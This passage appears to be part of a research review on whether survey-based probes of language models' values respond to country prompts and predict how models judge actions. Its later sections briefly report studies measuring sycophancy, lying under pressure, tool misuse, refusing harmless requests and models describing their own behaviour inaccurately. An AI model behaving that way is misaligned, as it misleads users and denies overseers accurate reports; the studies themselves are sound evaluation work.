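Shen and colleagues cite the roadmap as a reason to want stable distributions but propose no alignment method. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, set out criteria for a convincing test of steerability. A persona must bring the answers closer to independent human data, since a change alone proves little. The improvement should hold after rewording, and the answers should not change on questions where the groups hardly differ. Shen and colleagues meet the human-data requirement and average over formats, but do not separately examine questions on which countries agree.

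### Country prompts in newer models

Newer models also respond to a country, but the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three wordings in seven languages and 13 countries. The table shows how much each wording reduced the distance from the country's respondents, which started between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

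| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best on three of the four models. This suggests that a model can contain information about a country's answers that it doesn't use when prompted to answer as a person from there. A weak response to a persona is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks that information.

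Most of the distance from the human answers remained even in the best results, but part of it was unavoidable. The study collected 21,008 responses, one per question for each model, wording and country, and a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees. If people split 50/30/15/5 across four options, even the best single choice leaves a distance of 0.25 on this scale.

The models adjusted best on religion and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the high level of trust among Chinese respondents. Gains were also small for the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and Qwen's predictions for all three were further from respondents' answers than the answers it gave when no country was named. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), country prompts brought seven of eight models closer overall to the six countries tested, but the combined distance from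 Iran grew by 3.5%.

A model's answers can shift in the right direction from country to country and still differ too little. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday situations, then compared the predictions with ratings from more than 25,000 people. The spread between societies in the predictions was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. The models were also weak at predicting which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

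Eriksson and colleagues studied norms of conduct rather than the broader values in the WVS, and they asked for averages. Still, their finding shows that an improvement score can establish little, because a model that moved a short way towards each country's answers would improve on every country, as in Shen and colleagues' test, and could still miss more than half of the difference between countries. Translation into the local language helped only modestly. Survey staff had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

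### Training on survey answers

If prompts have limited effects, developers can train a model on the survey data instead. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,000 people's answers to the WVS and its European sister survey, drawn from 20 countries, into about 500,000 training examples. It used only questions about what people ought to do, leaving out those about personal habits and beliefs about how the world is. For each person and group of related questions, a language model wrote everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that did not.

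They trained separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to prefer the fitting replies. Then they gave the models 900 new dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures, and had GPT-5 Mini score the written answers on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Demographic prompting reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those reductions was statistically significant. These results may understate how well prompting can work, since the prompt only stated where the user was from, which was the least effective wording for all four models in the 2026 comparison above.

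Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan noticed the difference too, with about a 66% chance of picking the trained model's answer over the original's as more typical of their country, although the result for Brazil alone was not significant. The preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions, because Agarwal and colleagues had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most.

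The trained models were still far too alike, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. A different training method raised this to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that matching a country's values faithfully may be undesirable. Where many respondents say that men should have more right to a job than women, a representative model would have to defend that view, and a model that assumed every user from the country held it would be stereotyping.

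### Matching each answer but not the pattern

Comparing one question at a time can also hide a failure. Suppose half of a population favours both a larger public role for religion and mothers staying at home with young children, and the other half opposes both. A model that answers yes to each question half the time, independently, matches the population on both questions. But half of its simulated people hold a combination of views that nobody in the population holds.

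Libovický measured such patterns by correlating the answers to each pair of questions, across respondents in the survey and across repeated runs of a model. The self-correlation distance compares the two sets of correlations. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the human populations of different countries.

Mistral came closest to American respondents' average answers when it reasoned step by step and Libovický sampled its answers. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62, far greater than that between any two human populations. Its answers were too tightly linked, as if its simulated respondents followed a few fixed sets of opinions. Llama 3 was further from the average answers, at 0.059, but its self-correlation distance was lower, at 1.29. Libovický asked all the questions within one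 conversation, so the answers may be too tightly linked partly because the model stayed consistent with its earlier replies.

The same problem can arise between groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall share of 50% but is wrong about both groups. The alignment score Shen and colleagues use treats each question separately and each country as a whole, so a model could get a perfect score and still make either error.

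## Expressiveness: whether probed values predict how a model judges actions

Besides using country prompts to test how a value representation responds to a model's input, Shen and colleagues tested whether the representation is related to the model's output. People care about a model's values largely because they expect them to indicate how it will behave, so a useful probe should at least predict which actions the model favours. The researchers measured this value–action agreement by comparing each model's survey answers with its ratings of actions in everyday situations.

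### Scenarios written by GPT-4

GPT-4-turbo wrote the situations. For each survey question, it was given two opposing answers and a few handwritten examples, and asked to write ten situations of 10 to 30 words about a character called PersonX. Each situation came with two actions, one for each answer. The situations could not mention the survey question, and both actions had to be "appropriate and ethical".

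In one scenario for the question about the importance of family, PersonX's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in so that the couple can care for them better. PersonX either agrees and starts preparing a room, an action that represents the view that family is very important, or suggests an assisted living facility nearby, which represents the opposite view.

Shen and colleagues kept a scenario only if GPT-4 judged that it was realistic, that the survey question was relevant to it, and that each action implied the corresponding answer. They had two other models check 200 samples. Llama-3.1-70B approved at least 99.5% on every criterion, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 90.5% of the situations as realistic and about 92% of the actions as implying the intended answer. One situation Claude rated unrealistic was PersonX receiving a large inheritance from a distant relative. The researchers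 considered such rejections debatable.

These checks show that several models interpret the scenarios the same way, but people may read them differently. For example, someone who cares a lot about family might suggest assisted living because the parents need professional care. The researchers did not examine every example themselves. If an action does not express the intended value, the measured agreement falls even if the probe is accurate.

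### From survey answers to a correlation

The model rates how much it favours each action separately. The researchers reduce the value representation to two numbers by adding up the probabilities of the options towards each end of the scale. Suppose a model gives "very important" a probability of 0.5, "rather important" 0.2, "not very important" 0.2 and "not at all important" 0.1, so that the totals are 0.7 and 0.3. If the model rates preparing a room at 8 and suggesting assisted living at 6, the scenario adds two pairs to the data, (0.7, 8) and (0.3, 6).

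Pearson's correlation measures how closely the weights *w* and the ratings *s* follow a straight line over all the pairs:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (w_j-\bar w)(s_j-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j-\bar w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Shen and colleagues also report Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. They averaged the value representations over prompt styles and option formats before calculating either correlation.

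This design limits how high the correlation can be. All the scenarios for a question share the same two weights, so the weights cannot explain why a model rates one family-first action higher than another. For example, a model may approve of taking in elderly parents but not of missing an exam for a cousin's party. If half the variation in ratings came from such differences between scenarios, the correlation could not exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, even with a perfect probe. The rule that both actions must be acceptable may lower the correlation further, because there is little variation to predict if a model rates nearly every action 7 or 8.

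### Mostly weak correlations

The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models. In most cases, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4. (The July 2025 preprint by Shen and colleagues gives 0.1 to 0.3.) Some of the smaller models, and those that followed instructions poorly, had no significant correlation or a negative one. The text method did better on a few models, reaching about 0.4 on the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but it was not consistently better.

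On the two largest models, removing label bias raised Pearson's correlation a little:

| Model | Method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Token | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Sequence | 0.334 | 0.367 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Token | 0.346 | 0.403 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Sequence | 0.361 | 0.393 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that the probed values account for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the ratings. If both measures followed a bell curve, an action whose matching answers had above-median weight would get an above-median rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

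Shen and colleagues conclude that current probes give limited insight into a model's actual behaviour. A correlation of 0.35 supports this only if the ratings reasonably represent behaviour, if measurement noise did not mask a stronger correlation, and if 0.35 is low by some reasonable standard.

### Ratings, choices and written answers

The models in this test judge what PersonX does but never act themselves, and a person can approve of a choice they would not make. The link between probed values and behaviour might therefore be stronger or weaker than the weak link to these ratings. Several other studies test something closer to behaviour, and most find that agreement falls as the task becomes less like a questionnaire.

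Hua Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models to choose an action instead of rating one. They first asked seven models whether they agreed with a value in a given setting, then had them choose between two actions, one expressing agreement with the value and the other disagreement. The dataset contains 14,784 actions covering 56 of Schwartz's values in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as work and religion. Hua Shen, who led the study according to NYU Shanghai's *When AI Says One Thing but Does Another*, is not Siqi Shen, although both presented papers on this subject at EMNLP 2025.

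The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, looks much worse, ranging from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect. The score is low partly because it measures how well "disagree" answers are predicted, and only 20% to 30% of the answers were "disagree". Random guessing would score about 0.3. The conflict rate, however, overstates consistency, because answers that are mostly "agree" often match by chance. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks, with no connection between them, its answers would still match 62.5% of the time.

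In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose an action that expressed it. NYU Shanghai describes the action as a home assistant making a family's healthcare decisions and ensuring that everyone follows them. But in the experiment the model only chose between two written descriptions, so this too is indirect evidence of how it would behave.

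Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings, choices and free answers on the same 5,144 situations. Of their 35 model set-ups, 17 gave enough usable ratings and choices. In all 17, the model tended to choose the response it had rated higher when shown each one alone. It did so about 73% of the time in the median set-up, counting ties in the ratings as half. The effect passed all the statistical checks in 10 set-ups.

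Free answers agreed less with ratings and choices than those two formats agreed with each other. The researchers ranked ten Schwartz values by how strongly the answers in each format expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. A standard 40-item values questionnaire, the closest equivalent to the WVS in this study, had almost no correlation with the free answers (0.04, from 14 set-ups).

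The low figures for free text may partly reflect the scoring. Software had to infer the values in each answer, and the main scoring method found no values in almost half of the answers. No set-up met the researchers' standard for coverage, so the results do not establish that free text expresses different values. They do show that we cannot assume a link between ratings and choices extends to what a model writes.

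In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) studied advice to users, which is closer to what chatbots do every day. They asked four models how far advice in a given situation should encourage each of ten values, then had them write the advice. The score for agreement between the models' answers and their advice was between 0.40 and 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for three of them, including GPT-4o, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

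These scores probably overstate the conflict. Rakshit and colleagues counted a value that the advice did not mention as neutral, so a model inclined to encourage five values but whose advice mentioned only two would lose points for the other three, even though leaving a value out is different from advising against it. The labels also came from GPT-4.1 models, whose agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect.

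### How much could noise explain?

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not random error. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_w \times \text{reliability}_s}$$

If the true correlation were 0.6, and the probed values had a reliability of 0.6 and the ratings 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.42, or about 0.39. A result in the range that Shen and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a fairly strong underlying link. The weak agreement is also not independent of the robustness results, because the probe instability those tests showed may account for some of it.

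The gains from removing label bias fit this explanation, but their small size suggests that it has limits. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were the steadiest models in the prompt tests, and the researchers had already averaged over several formats. Format noise should therefore matter less for these two models than for the others, yet their correlations stayed around 0.4 or below. Calculating how much noise remained would require estimating the reliability of both measures, for example by asking for each rating several times in different wordings.

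In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) made this correction for a related question. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits, including caution and wordiness. The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses for the same traits.

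The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they were not just noise. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation for wordiness from 0.40 to 0.71, but the correlations for the other four traits were still between −0.18 and 0.26. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

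Noise therefore does not explain most of the gap that Contreras found. But unlike Shen and colleagues, Contreras asked models to describe their behaviour, not their values. Contreras also tested whether questionnaires can rank models against each other, whereas Shen and colleagues tested whether one model's answers to different questions predict its own ratings. A probe could fail at one of these tasks and succeed at the other.

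### What would count as a strong link?

Shen and colleagues report no human baseline, so it is hard to say whether 0.35 is a poor result for a model or roughly what anyone would get from these questions and scenarios.

Broad traits predict specific acts weakly in people too. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) cite a study of the ten everyday behaviours most closely linked to each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The average correlation between a trait and its ten behaviours ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the trait. They explain that values are still meaningful because they appear in a pattern of behaviour over time, while any single act also depends on the situation. A person who values kindness is not kind on every occasion, but is more sensitive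 to situations that call for it.

By that standard, 0.2 to 0.4 is not especially low. The comparison is loose, however, because those correlations show whether people who score higher on a trait do something more often than other people, not how one person's answers to many questions compare. Shen and colleagues' test should be easier in some respects, because GPT-4-turbo wrote each action to match an answer to a survey question, and the model only has to rate the action, whereas people have to overcome habit, expense and temptation to act on their values. A proper baseline would have people answer the same survey questions and rate the same actions. Averaging the ratings over all the scenarios for a question would also come closer to measuring a pattern than the present test.

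### More specific questions

If broad questions are part of the problem, narrower ones should predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They compared Big Five questions with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that act. According to the paper, broad traits in people rarely correlate with specific behaviour above 0.20, while intentions correlate at about 0.47.

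The models then completed four tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and question versions, and calculated whether changes in its answers correlated with changes in its behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
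|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, close to the human figure. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average for the specific questions to 0.25. On that task, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses, which the researchers expected because the theory covers deliberate behaviour.

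Much of the link disappeared when the models did the task in a new conversation. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive correlation overall. For sycophancy, the models' answers about themselves stayed fairly consistent between the two set-ups, but their behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the earlier answers in the conversation had influenced the behaviour. A model may resist pressure because it has just written that it will, which reveals little about what it would do otherwise.

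This supports the objection that survey questions can be too broad, but it also shows that narrower questions don't always solve the problem. Shen and colleagues' probing prompts contain only a survey question and its options, so their test is closer to the one with separate conversations, where correlations ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative depending on the task. A single average over 206 survey questions could hide similar differences between, say, religion and political participation.

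### Does the link reflect the model's own values?

Even the modest positive correlations may overstate how much a probe reveals about a particular model. Nearly any chatbot will say that family is important and approve of caring for elderly parents. Its survey answers would then predict its ratings of actions because both reflect common opinion, and another model's survey answers might predict those ratings equally well.

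Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this kind of control on models' predictions of their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations included tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and tool misuse. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all far newer than those in Shen and colleagues' study. Each model estimated how often it would show a behaviour under different conditions, and they correlated these estimates with its measured behaviour.

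When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.09 when the situation was presented as a conflict between the model's values, and to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test items. With the same items, the model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated more strongly with its own behaviour (0.28), as did the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Even with the exact items, the median prediction reached only 27% of the correlation that measurement noise would have allowed, so noise does not account for the weak results.

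Shen and colleagues could apply a similar control without collecting new data, by correlating each model's action ratings with the probed values of the other models. If those correlations were also around 0.35, the survey answers would reflect opinions that the models share. If they were much lower, even a weak correlation between a model's ratings and its own probed values would be evidence that the probe had measured something specific to that model.
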